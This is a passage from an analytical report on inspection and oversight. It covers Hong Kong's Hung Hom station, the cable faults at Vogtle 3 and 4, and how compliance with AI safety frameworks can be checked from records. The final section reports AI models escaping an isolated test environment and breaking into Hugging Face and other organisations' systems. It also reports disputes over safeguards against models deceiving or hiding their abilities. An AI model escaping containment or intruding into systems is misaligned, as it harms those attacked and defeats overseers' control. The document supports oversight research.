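In some places the coupler sat within the slab, next to a beam along the top of the wall, and a bar could be badly connected at either end. The assessors combined the defect rates for the two sides, allowed for the small number of samples, and calculated a strength reduction of 68.3 per cent. They applied it to one part of the station, Area A, without opening any concrete there. Mike Glover, an engineer giving evidence for MTR, relied on calculations by the firm Ove Arup, which put the pass rate at 88 per cent for a connection with one exposed side and 77 per cent for one with two. The strength reduction would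 then be only 12 or 23 per cent. The statisticians for the Government and Leighton also disagreed on fundamental points, and the commissioners did not choose between their methods.

These differences affected whether the design had enough spare strength. Three engineering firms agreed that at least 40 per cent of the capacity of the upper slab's top steel was spare where the slab met the wall. That margin covers a reduction of 36.6 per cent but not one of 68.3 per cent.

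For the tunnels and sidings, MTR assumed a 35 per cent reduction wherever Leighton had used couplers instead of the overlapping bars in the approved design. The figure came from the station's lower slab. Nobody had tested it by opening up couplers in the sidings, where fixers had mostly worked with better light and more room. About 150 metres of the sidings' walls were nevertheless strengthened because of it.

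### Safe as built, or safe by the code

The Commission treated "safe and fit for purpose" as a single test. The station passed if it could function safely as a station, without physical restrictions on its operation, for its design life of 120 years. The dispute was about whether a structure could pass this test without complying with Hong Kong's building code.

In February 2019, before the opening-up was complete, the commissioners found the station box safe. They also found that it breached the contract in material respects but did not need strengthening, as The Construction Index reported. In its assessment that July, MTR proposed strengthening it anyway, to reach the safety level in the code. MTR's lawyer then told the inquiry that the station was safe without the work, which was meant to achieve compliance.

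McQuillan, Glover and Nick Southward, Leighton's expert, agreed that the station was safe as built. One of their main arguments was that, where the upper slab meets the walls, the slab's weight pulls on the top steel and squeezes the bottom. McQuillan therefore said that every bottom coupler there could be defective without making the slab unsafe. The code still required half as much steel at the bottom as at the top, so a defective coupler there could breach the code without affecting the strength.

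They also pointed out that the upper slab had already carried its heaviest load. During construction it spanned the gap between the walls without the supports it has now and showed no distress. Trains and passengers would add less than 10 per cent. This is strong evidence against a gross weakness in the slab, but weaker evidence about whether the joints will last 120 years.

James Lau, the Government's expert, was more worried about durability. He accepted that a partly inserted bar could be strong enough, but argued that the connection might stretch permanently and let small cracks form. The other three thought seven engaged threads were enough, and attributed the movement in laboratory tests to the threads settling into place. They also noticed a flaw in BOSA's inspection rule, which allowed two threads to show. A connection passes the stretch test only if the two bars meet firmly inside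 the coupler, and they may not do so when two threads are showing. An inspector could therefore have followed the rule exactly and still approved connections that Lau considered inadequate.

Lau assumed there were no shear links wherever the openings had not revealed any. The others objected to ignoring all the links in those areas and noted that the concrete was stronger than the design required.

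The Government argued that safety is meaningful only when judged against an objective standard, which in Hong Kong is the code. McQuillan replied that a structure can be safe without fully complying with the code. His argument was stronger on the risk of collapse, because he could use the measured strength of the concrete and the loads the slab had carried. But a code's safety margins also cover undiscovered defects, and opening up the concrete had given good reason to expect more of them.

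The commissioners had decided that they must be "sure" about safety, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities they used for other questions. In the final report, they were sure that the station would be safe once MTR had strengthened it, because all four experts agreed that it would be. They wrote that the later evidence had not changed their earlier finding, but they declined to rule on whether the strengthening was necessary.

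### Strengthening and cost

In the station box, MTR planned to drill in extra bars and thicken the slab along about 65 metres of Area A, and to drill more bars into about 60 metres of the east wall. It also planned to add or replace shear reinforcement and to seal leaks. Because drilling could cut sound steel, MTR proposed to locate the existing bars with pilot holes first. By the end of January 2020 it had largely finished the sidings' walls, and it expected to complete the rest by about June.

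The cost of the strengthening is hard to separate from that of the delay. In 2019 MTR decided to open part of the line early, which raised the expected cost of the project from HK$97.1 billion to at least HK$99.1 billion. According to the South China Morning Post, the company agreed to pay the extra HK$2 billion and to negotiate with the Government over other costs arising from Hung Hom.

The commissioners had first wanted sensors in the walls and slabs, but engineers persuaded them that such sensitive instruments would set off false alarms. The commissioners instead recommended regular visual inspections for perhaps five years. A paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2021) reports that five years of monitoring began that April. The monitoring covers groundwater and the condition of the structure, and includes inspections at critical places where the construction records were insufficient.

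## Vogtle 3 and 4: planned inspection hours and the cable faults of 2021

At Watts Bar and Hung Hom, people had to work out years later what inspectors had checked. For two new reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, the NRC decided in advance which tests the plant had to pass, which of them NRC inspectors would check, and roughly how many hours the checks would take.

Southern Nuclear Operating Company was the licensee. The reactors' designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt during construction, and the project changed its lead contractors. By 2020 Bechtel, which had been the main contractor at Midland, was handling construction and quality control.

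### A licence with the tests written in

Vogtle 3 and 4 were the first reactors to complete a newer licensing process, in which a single licence covers both construction and operation. Under the older process, a utility got a permit to build a plant and later applied for a licence to run it. The NRC issued the Vogtle licences in February 2012. Each includes a list of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC). By law, the list must be "necessary and sufficient" to give the NRC reasonable assurance, once the licensee has met all of it, that the plant conforms to its licence and the rules.

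According to the *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (Nist and Lopez-Santiago, 2024), Southern Nuclear carried out every test on the list and sent the NRC a closure notice for each item, explaining how it had met the criteria. The NRC reviewed every notice but inspected only a sample of the work. After the company declared the whole list complete, the NRC had to decide whether all the criteria were met before the company could load fuel.

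Unit 3's list began with 875 items. Southern Nuclear found the paperwork excessive and, with the NRC's approval, merged or deleted items until 398 remained. Some of the merged items were so large that the company could not close them until near the end of construction, even when parts of the work had been finished for years.

A list agreed in advance makes "reasonable assurance" less vague, but it also makes the exact wording matter a great deal. One item required a coating with a density of at least 100 pounds per cubic foot. A batch measured 99.88, so the company had to write an analysis to justify using it. Another item specified nitrogen for a test, and the company needed a licence amendment to use compressed air, which would have worked equally well. An item on access control was worded too loosely. Southern Nuclear read it as a check that the barriers were in the right places, while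 the NRC expected proof that they worked.

### Choosing the sample

The NRC called the items it planned to inspect "targeted". Its staff grouped the list into families of similar work, ranked the items by how much an inspection would contribute to safety, and at first required at least one targeted item in every family. They also targeted every item on security and emergency planning.

According to the NRC's *Detailed cROP Description*, which outlines the agency's construction oversight, the staff planned to inspect most of the targeted items in a family before closing the others, which inspectors might not have seen. The inspected items therefore served as evidence for the rest.

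This works only if the members of a family are alike. Nist and Lopez-Santiago give welding as an example of work that looks similar but can differ. Welders on the reactor coolant system and on the building's steel modules worked for different companies, to different codes and under different quality assurance programmes, so good welds in one place are weak evidence of good welds in the other.

Like the NRC's earlier judgment samples, the targeted items cannot give a defect rate for the rest.

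### Thirty-five thousand hours per reactor

The NRC estimated that inspection would take 35,000 hours per unit, or 70,000 for Vogtle's two, according to *Construction Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment for Calendar Year 2016* by McCree (2017), then the agency's executive director for operations. The 35,000 hours included 5,000 for reactive inspections, which are by definition additional to the baseline. The NRC's web page *Construction Reactor Oversight Process (cROP)* therefore uses "baseline" loosely when it puts the baseline programme at about 35,000 hours "over the course of the construction project", wording that could mean one reactor or the whole site.

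The hours actually spent follow from percentages that Nist and Lopez-Santiago reported for the dates when the NRC cleared each unit to load fuel:

| Direct inspection | Estimate per unit | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered by ITAAC | 15,000 | 19,350 | 10,200 |
| Construction and operating programmes | 10,000 | 12,200 | 7,000 |
| Reactive inspections and allegations | 5,000 | under 750 | under 600 |
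| Technical support | 5,000 | 2,250 | 1,400 |
| Total | 35,000 | about 34,500 | about 19,000 |

Nist and Lopez-Santiago concluded that the effort for the two units together was close to the estimate. That is true of the first two rows, which total 48,750 hours against an estimated 50,000, but across all four rows the NRC used fewer than 54,000 of the estimated 70,000 hours.

This was still far more than in the 1970s, at about 2,400 hours per reactor per year between the licence and permission to load fuel, compared with the 430 on-site hours that Hendrie reported for 1978. The Vogtle figure, however, also includes reading test documents and technical support. If an average of 5,000 people had each worked 2,000 hours a year at Vogtle for eleven years, the NRC would have spent one hour for about every 2,000 hours of labour. A similar estimate for 1978 was one hour for every 7,000.

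### What a count of hours can measure

Direct hours are the time inspectors spend looking at work, watching tests or reading the licensee's test documents. Counting them shows how much time the NRC spent on inspection and whether it kept to its plan, but is a poor measure of how much of the plant the inspectors covered. By the end of 2016, the NRC had used 39 per cent of the hours planned for programme inspections at the four reactors of this type then under construction, but had finished only 14 per cent of the inspections. McCree warned against comparing the two figures, because one inspection may take 8 hours and another 40, and inspectors have to keep returning to subjects such as quality assurance.

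Inspection hours also rise when a project is in trouble. Unit 3 needed more hours than Unit 4, partly because its builders had to redo more work. When the contractors changed, inspectors had to examine the quality assurance programme again. A high total may therefore reflect thorough oversight, a badly run project or both.

The total also depends on what work is available to inspect. Early in construction, inspectors spent many hours on concrete and steel modules because that was the work under way. Nist and Lopez-Santiago thought this might have been more time than the risk justified. The direct inspection hours also exclude preparation, travel and report writing. Kozak Innovative Safety Solutions, a company that commented on the programme, put these indirect hours at about three times the direct ones.

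### Six hundred cable faults

The reactor's safety-related electrical equipment is split into four divisions so that one can fail without disabling the others. Cables from different divisions must be kept apart from each other and from non-safety cables, because an electrical fault in one cable can damage others nearby. Inside a cabinet, the minimum gap is one inch. The overinspectors at Midland had found no mixing of cables that should be separate.

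According to the NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Units 3 and 4* (2021), the report of its special inspection, the problems at Unit 3 came to light in this order:

| Date | Who | What they found or did |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Southern Nuclear | Found badly seated nuts on six battery racks |
| November–December 2020 | Southern Nuclear | Walked along cable routes and wrote 57 reports of cables too close together |
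| January 2021 | Southern Nuclear | Began a study of the root cause |
| 18 March 2021 | Southern Nuclear | Ordered work to stop |
| 20 April 2021 | NRC | Found safety-related and ordinary cables tied together inside switchgear cabinets |
| 28 April 2021 | Southern Nuclear | Finished the study, which counted about 600 discrepancies in 22 systems |
| 25 June 2021 | Southern Nuclear | Notified the NRC of a significant breakdown in quality assurance |

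Construction monitors working for the state of Georgia also reported more than 600 cases and weak first-time quality, meaning crews had to redo too much of their work.

The special inspection ran from 21 June to 2 July. If its six inspectors each worked two normal weeks, they spent 480 hours, the same as the Midland team in 1981. The Vogtle team compared the company's procedures with the hardware, walked through both units, and asked why quality control had missed so much.

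### Who found the faults first

Southern Nuclear found the cable separation problem first, by looking at finished work. The NRC's final letter, *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* (2021), credits the company with the discovery. A later NRC list of findings credits the NRC instead and dates the discovery to 25 January 2021, the day the company opened its root cause study. The letter is more convincing because it explains how each problem was found.

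The NRC was first to find the cables tied together in the switchgear. Southern Nuclear then checked all 16 cabinets that shut down the reactor or trip its coolant pumps, and found inadequate separation in every one. The company said in its formal response, *SNC Position and Additional Information for the Final Significance Determination*, that its own investigation would have found these faults anyway.

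That is possible, but the investigation's original scope was too narrow, according to the special inspection. It concentrated on the cable separation covered by ITAAC and did not consider panels and junction boxes. The company did not record the need to look inside them until 6 July, eleven weeks after the NRC's discovery.

Some of the faulty work had passed quality control in November 2019, a year before Southern Nuclear's walkdowns. During 2020 the pandemic also led the NRC to replace part of its on-site inspection with remote review of records, which is a poor way to find physical faults such as two cables tied together.

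### Why quality control accepted the work

Quality control had approved 26 work packages, the sets of instructions and sign-offs for particular jobs, without noticing the faults in them. In its root cause study, Southern Nuclear blamed a culture in which people did not follow or enforce standards. That may be right, but there were also more specific causes.

The instructions for the battery racks did not specify exactly how to install the nuts and braces, and the inspection forms were just as general. It was hard to tell from the forms what a signature covered. The company also found that electricians, field engineers and quality control inspectors had trouble locating and understanding some of the design requirements. Its remedies included a new template on which inspectors would record how many items they had checked and where.

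Another weakness was that Bechtel's instructions told inspectors to verify cable separation at the end of a job but not at intervals during it. Unlike most attributes, separation depends on two cables, so an inspector can correctly approve a safety-related cable and another crew can later run a lighting cable too close to it. In March 2021, Southern Nuclear's quality assurance staff issued a finding that crews installing ordinary equipment were harming safety-related systems in this general way. Later work does not excuse the approval of the 26 packages, because their faults were already there when the inspectors approved them.

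Southern Nuclear argued that the problem was smaller than it looked. Its first survey had found separation faults in 7 per cent of the installations. Only about 22 per cent of the sampled work had completed quality control inspection, so in the company's view inspectors might still have caught many of the faults. The NRC replied that the figures covered only what the company had found by the end of April and left out loose bolts, wrong clamps and other structural faults in the cable supports.

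Even with better figures, nobody could have calculated what share of the faults the inspectors missed, because nobody knew how many they had caught. Inspectors had often asked workers to fix a fault on the spot without recording it. Seabrook's records had a similar gap, because reviewers there had informally returned bad film to the contractor.

### Why the corrective action system failed

Before November 2020 there were very few reports of cable faults, because staff treated the faults as "work in progress" and did not enter them in the corrective action system. Fixing a fault on the spot makes that cable safe, but with more reports someone might have noticed a trend that pointed to a general problem.

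The system was also slow when people did use it. NRC inspectors found that the company had recorded some of the structural faults but not corrected them promptly. In December 2020, the quality assurance staff named damage from ordinary installation work as their top concern, but they did not issue a formal finding until March 2021, after more cases. When the company later studied the matter, it did not examine why they had waited.

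Southern Nuclear had also missed earlier warnings. When it looked for similar cases elsewhere, it searched the previous five years for "IEEE 384", the name of the separation standard. The search did not find a 1985 NRC notice about the same kind of fault at American plants under construction, or a case discovered in 2015 at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in Japan. Five years was longer than the company's procedure required, but most comparable American construction dated from the 1980s.

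This failure also undermined the NRC's oversight. The NRC relied on a licensee's corrective action system to deal with minor findings, and expected any weakness in that system to cause problems its inspectors would notice. At Vogtle, the habit of making unrecorded repairs hid the weakness from both the company and the NRC.

### Grading the findings

The NRC grades construction findings green, white, yellow or red, in rising order of safety significance. In August 2021, it proposed a white grade for the failure to identify and correct faults, and a grade above green for the cables in the switchgear. It graded a third finding, on badly installed cable supports, green.

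Southern Nuclear objected that the first two findings described the same failure, with the same root cause and remedies. The NRC answered that one finding concerned the failure to report and correct faults, that the other concerned the failure to install cables as designed, and that different people had found them. The company had a reasonable point about the cause, but the second finding also showed that the faults extended into equipment that shuts down the reactor.

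On the first finding, the company also argued that the faults affected only part of the cable support system. The NRC kept the finding at white because the faults affected all four divisions.

The switchgear finding was harder to grade. The NRC's standard table pointed to yellow because it ranks each system by how much more likely core damage would be if that system failed completely. But a cable that is too close to another has not failed, and it does harm only if the other cable develops a fault that spreads. If losing a system would make core damage 1,000 times as likely, but poor separation has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing that loss, then poor separation roughly doubles the overall risk of core damage.

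Southern Nuclear calculated that the added risk of core damage was below one in a million, which would make the finding green. NRC staff accepted that yellow was too high and saw merit in the company's method. But they doubted the company's data on how often cables fail, and were concerned that the same mistake in every division could disable several at once. In November the NRC settled on white, a judgment between the two calculations, and explained which uncertainties had led to it.

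Rating the findings white rather than yellow affected how closely the NRC would watch the project. A yellow finding would have triggered a higher level of oversight. Two white findings in the same area of construction would have done the same until around 2016, when the NRC relaxed its rules and raised the number to three. Because Unit 3 had only two, it moved up one level, which meant a supplemental inspection once Southern Nuclear said it was ready. The NRC had not held that inspection by January 2022, so it kept both findings open.

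The repairs contributed to delays. ENR's *NRC Cites Vogtle Safety Violations as Georgia Power Projects Construction Delays* reported that the owner pushed back the start dates for both reactors by several months just as the preliminary findings came out.

### Permission to load fuel

Southern Nuclear's main remedy was to inspect every room in the containment and auxiliary buildings. Crews put up scaffolding and lifted tray covers to reach hidden faults, and quality control inspectors checked the repairs. The company also retrained workers and inspectors and began checking the inside of panels. NRC inspectors planned their own room-by-room inspections to follow up.

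This was much better evidence than the original sign-offs because it covered whole rooms and people knew what to look for. After its supplemental inspection, the NRC eventually judged the company's analysis and corrections adequate and closed both white findings.

During the repairs, the company in one case had no quality control process to confirm that workers had dealt with every separation fault inside a panel. On 21 June 2022, NRC inspectors found that the cables for four valves did not meet the separation requirements in one of the ITAAC, and they graded the finding green.

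Southern Nuclear declared Unit 3's list complete on 29 July 2022, and the NRC cleared the unit to load fuel five days later, on 3 August. The staff had already spent years reviewing closure notices and inspecting work. They based the decision on their review of all 398 notices, their inspections of a sample of the work, and the number and significance of the findings. Unit 3 entered commercial operation a year later. The NRC cleared Unit 4 to load fuel on 28 July 2023.

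Southern Nuclear had searched for the known separation problem room by room, and the NRC had checked the results, so it was reasonable to conclude that the company had dealt with it. For types of fault that nobody had looked for, the NRC relied more on its own selective sample and the company's notices.

### A fixed sample and a moving schedule

The lessons-learned report concluded that the NRC had been too rigid in selecting ITAAC for inspection in advance. The builders kept changing their schedule and postponing jobs that inspectors had prepared to watch, so inspectors spent time "chasing" those jobs instead of examining the work under way. The rules also made them sample every significant section of an inspection procedure, even where this added little.

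Nist and Lopez-Santiago recommended that inspectors choose a representative sample from any area of construction as work proceeds, arguing that this would give equal assurance with less wasted effort. They headed the Vogtle project office and the NRC's construction inspection division, so they were partly judging their own programme, but their complaint about scheduling is believable because Southern Nuclear made it too.

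"Equal assurance" is less certain. A fixed list at least keeps inspectors from drifting towards work that is easy to see, as they did with the concrete and steel modules. If they choose freely on the day, they may sample whatever is convenient. The NRC could avoid both problems by drawing jobs at random from each week's actual work and using judgment to add the most important ones.

### How much inspection the next reactors should get

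Southern Nuclear and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, want the NRC to spend less effort on minor construction faults. They point out that an unfuelled reactor cannot expose the public to radiation, and that the licensee must correct faults before the plant runs. Southern Nuclear counted at least seven issues in three years that had taken more effort than they deserved. NRC staff agreed that their grading method often led to long analyses of faults that turned out to have very low significance.

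This argument assumes that the licensee finds its faults before loading fuel, and that part of the system failed at Vogtle. The industry also proposed that faults the licensee finds itself should normally be treated as minor violations at most. That would reward companies for looking for faults, but it would also have made the finding on 600 discrepancies and a broken reporting system a minor one.

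Unit 4 provides the best evidence for planning fewer inspection hours. It needed about 45 per cent fewer than Unit 3, and its builders had less work to redo. But they had already learned many lessons from building the same design on the same site, and a company building its first reactor of a new design would not have those lessons. Even at Unit 4, the special inspection found wrongly installed nuts of a kind already known from Unit 3.

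For future projects, Nist and Lopez-Santiago suggested planning inspections of small reactors based on the hours available each quarter, and taking more or fewer quality assurance samples depending on the licensee's performance. They also wanted the NRC to work out how many resident inspectors a site needs, "if any". When they reported in January 2024, the NRC was preparing a separate oversight programme for advanced reactors, which companies may build largely in factories. The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted the NRC to inspect those factories more and the building sites less.

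That would make sense if most of the welding and wiring moved indoors. However, under the quality assurance alternative it proposed in July 2026, the NRC could stop overseeing some suppliers. If it also cut inspections on site, it would have fewer chances to see the work in either place and would depend even more on the licensee's records of what suppliers and builders had done.

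## AI developers: judging from documents whether a safety framework was followed

At Vogtle, the licence listed the tests that the plant had to pass before it could load fuel. AI developers mostly set their own tests, in a document called a safety framework. It sets out which dangers the developer will test for, which safeguards it will apply and who decides. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12 companies had published one by May 2025. The frameworks mostly concern catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control over a model.

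Most frameworks are based on thresholds. The developer describes a dangerous level of ability, tests new models for it, and commits to adding stronger safeguards once a model reaches that level. Anyone can read the commitment, but most of the evidence that the developer kept it is in the developer's own files.

### What the records can show

Suppose a framework promises that staff will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and that a committee will review the results before release. Several kinds of record bear on whether the company kept that promise:

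| Record | What it can show | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, with its past versions | What the company had promised on a given date | Anyone |
| Test logs | Which version of the model staff tested, when and how | The developer |
| Risk report | How staff got from the results to a judgment about danger | The developer, though some publish a redacted version |
| Committee minutes and sign-offs | Who approved the release, when, and what they had read | The developer |
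| System card, the report that comes out with a new model | What the company chose to disclose about its tests and safeguards | Anyone |
| Incident report | What went wrong and when the company knew | The developer, and an authority if the law requires a report |

If the logs and minutes are accurate, they can show that the company followed its process, meaning that staff ran the test and the committee met before the release.

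It is harder to show that a company followed the process well than that it followed it at all. A test can be run on time but be too easy, and a committee can approve results it barely read. To judge how well the work was done, a reviewer needs expertise and often has to rerun some of the tests.

The model's safety also depends on how good the framework is. Homewood and colleagues leave that question to a separate "adequacy" review, because a company can comply fully with a framework that leaves out the danger that matters. The clean files for the Flamanville 3 reactor vessel had the same limitation.

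### What California, New York and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI companies' staff, the act covers developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations or have begun a training run of that size. The strictest duties apply to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million.

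Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe their approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators and the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Developers set the thresholds themselves, and the law makes whatever they promised enforceable.

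With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. About every three months, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes the summaries sent to the office as confidential.

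A company may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the redacted material for five years. This is better than the NRC's practice in 1978, when inspectors could throw away their field notes. But the rule covers only what the company cut from a published document, and the test logs the document is based on may never have been in it.

Nobody outside the company has to check any of this. According to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, earlier proposals in California would have required third-party audits, but the final law does not require them. Section 22757.12 also gives officials no routine right to examine test logs. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

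New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it was not specific enough, and later amendments brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Kodama and Chen describe two main differences between the laws. New York requires more detail in the framework, and it requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days.

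New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to receive the reports. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with the office. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) lets the office charge a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information. That gives the office a reason to check statements for accuracy, but $1,000 a day is a small sum for a large developer.

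The EU goes further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show in other ways that it complies. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their framework and a report on each model's risks. They must also have independent outsiders evaluate each new frontier model, unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 working days before release and, where security allows, a version of the model with few safeguards.

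The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and restrict the model's sale in the EU. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to evaluate the model matters most here because it lets the regulator rerun a test rather than rely on the company's log.

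### Anthropic's late evaluations

In October 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed the first year of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and reported that it had fallen short in four ways:

- It finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
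- It left some basic techniques out of some tests.
- In one subject area, it had not designed the tests to establish a "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin that the policy mentioned for models larger than the one tested.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The dates on two sets of test logs, both held by Anthropic, would show whether the testing was late. A three-day delay probably made no difference to safety, and the company wrote that its staff had used the time to improve the tests.

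The missing techniques are more serious because they affect whether the tests were any good. One of them was "best-of-N", in which testers let the model try a task several times and keep the best result. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10 per cent of its attempts, a tester who lets it try once will usually see it fail, but a tester who takes the best of ten attempts will see it succeed about 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). So a log can correctly show that staff ran the test on schedule even though the test made the model look much less capable than it was. Anthropic's internal capability report noted the omissions, so a reviewer with access to it could have found them and then rerun the tests to see whether they mattered.

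Anthropic's policy included a safety margin that the company could not measure, so no record could have shown whether it had that margin. Anthropic explained that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

The company responded partly by changing the policy, extending the three-month interval to six and clarifying the ambiguous passages. This resembles the "use as is" disposition at Midland. Such a change can be the right decision, since a rushed test may be worse than a late one. But someone who later compares the company's conduct with the current policy will find no discrepancy.

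The self-report is good evidence that Anthropic looked for lapses and was willing to publish small ones. It is weaker evidence that there were no others, because Anthropic did the search itself and judged how much each lapse mattered.

Reviewers also have to work out which version of the policy applied on a given date, much as the inspector at Watts Bar had to know the plant's code of record. Anthropic published five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, ending with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons, so the public version may be out of date for up to a month.

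The first of the five, version 3.0, was a complete rewrite. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the same day, predicts that some readers will be upset by the move away from "hard commitments" and notes that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy. Flexible goals may suit a fast-changing field, but it is harder to show that a company has broken a flexible goal than a hard commitment.

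Some thresholds also depend heavily on judgment. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It acknowledged that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed this threshold, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage work, which let outsiders examine some of the reasoning.

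### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In the same month, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, publicly alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its framework.

According to the Midas Project, that rating meant OpenAI had to apply special safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deception or hiding its abilities, and OpenAI appeared not to have done so before release. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said this model had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's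 wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model.

Part of the dispute is about what the framework required. Its text is public, but people read it differently. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought it was unambiguous. The most useful additional record would be something OpenAI wrote before the release, such as minutes of its Safety Advisory Group applying the narrower reading to an earlier model, because that would show that the company had not invented the reading to fit this release. OpenAI would hold any such minutes. Even with them, a court might decide that the published words mattered more than how staff had understood them.

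The other part is whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on proxy tests, which measure something thought to track autonomy, and on the judgment of internal experts. It also said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project argued that the company therefore could not prove its case, and that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also held the test results and the experts' written reasoning, which could show whether its conclusion was reasonable but not whether it was correct, because the company had no definitive test for autonomy.

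SB 53 excuses a misleading statement about compliance if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This excuse doesn't cover the separate duty to comply with the framework, so a company that honestly misread its own framework could still be in breach.

Southern Nuclear and the NRC had a similar disagreement at Vogtle over the wording of the access control test. The company could not load fuel until the NRC was satisfied, whereas a developer in California can release a model without any authority agreeing with its reading of its safety framework. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating OpenAI.

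### Tests that reached the internet

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. According to KultureGeek, a configuration error at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, had given Claude real internet access.

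California learned of OpenAI's incident because the company made it public. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules. This is probably because most of the incidents companies must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. According to Kodama and Chen's summary, the EU code requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt.

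In a multistate letter that August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. The relevant record would show who checked the environment's boundaries before the test, how and when, and OpenAI held that record if it existed.

Such a record would be less decisive than it sounds because, according to KQED, the models found a flaw that nobody had known about. An engineer could have done every planned check and recorded in good faith that there was no route to the internet. In Anthropic's case, the connection was already open, and somebody could have found it by trying to reach a website from inside the environment. Irregular or Anthropic would hold any record of such a test, and its presence or absence would be much better evidence of whether staff had been careful.

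The European Commission has asked Anthropic and OpenAI for records of this kind. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the requests covered safety, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies and how the two developers had since changed their risk assessments. It received their replies on 24 November.

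In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month or in January. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers.

It is not settled whether the AI Act applies to a model still in testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. On that interpretation, a company could have to account for a test that went wrong using records from a period when the rules did not yet apply. Whether those records exist would depend largely on the company's record-keeping habits.

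### Having an outsider check compliance

Homewood and colleagues proposed that companies hire an outside reviewer to check whether they follow their frameworks. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to such reviews. The more rigorous version works as follows:

1. Someone lists every commitment in the framework and the outcome each is meant to achieve.
2. For each outcome, the company or a contractor identifies or designs controls, which are specific practices that a reviewer can check.
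3. The company puts the controls into effect.
4. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls for each outcome and reports any that are missing.

The worked example concerns a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. The desired outcome is that the safety case stays accurate after release. The five controls include naming two people to monitor it, reviewing possible threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release.

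A reviewer can answer yes or no to each of these, which is an improvement on asking whether the company takes accuracy seriously. But a company could score five out of five with an out-of-date safety case if the people at the meetings had not noticed the problem, because the score mostly measures whether the company followed its process, not how well. A company can also raise its pass rate by adding easy controls, so scores can mislead in the same way as the attribute counts at Midland.

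The answer depends heavily on what the reviewer may see. Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four tiers:

- Structural records, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show how a company means to govern itself.
- Procedural records include internal reports and approval emails.
- Operational evidence comes from interviewing staff and watching them work.
- Technical evidence includes system logs and access to the models.

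In the "minimalist" version, an accounting firm would look only at structural records, and the company would announce that a review had taken place. Such a review could confirm that a safety committee exists but would hardly show whether the committee does anything. The "comprehensive" version uses all four tiers every year and includes a published summary.

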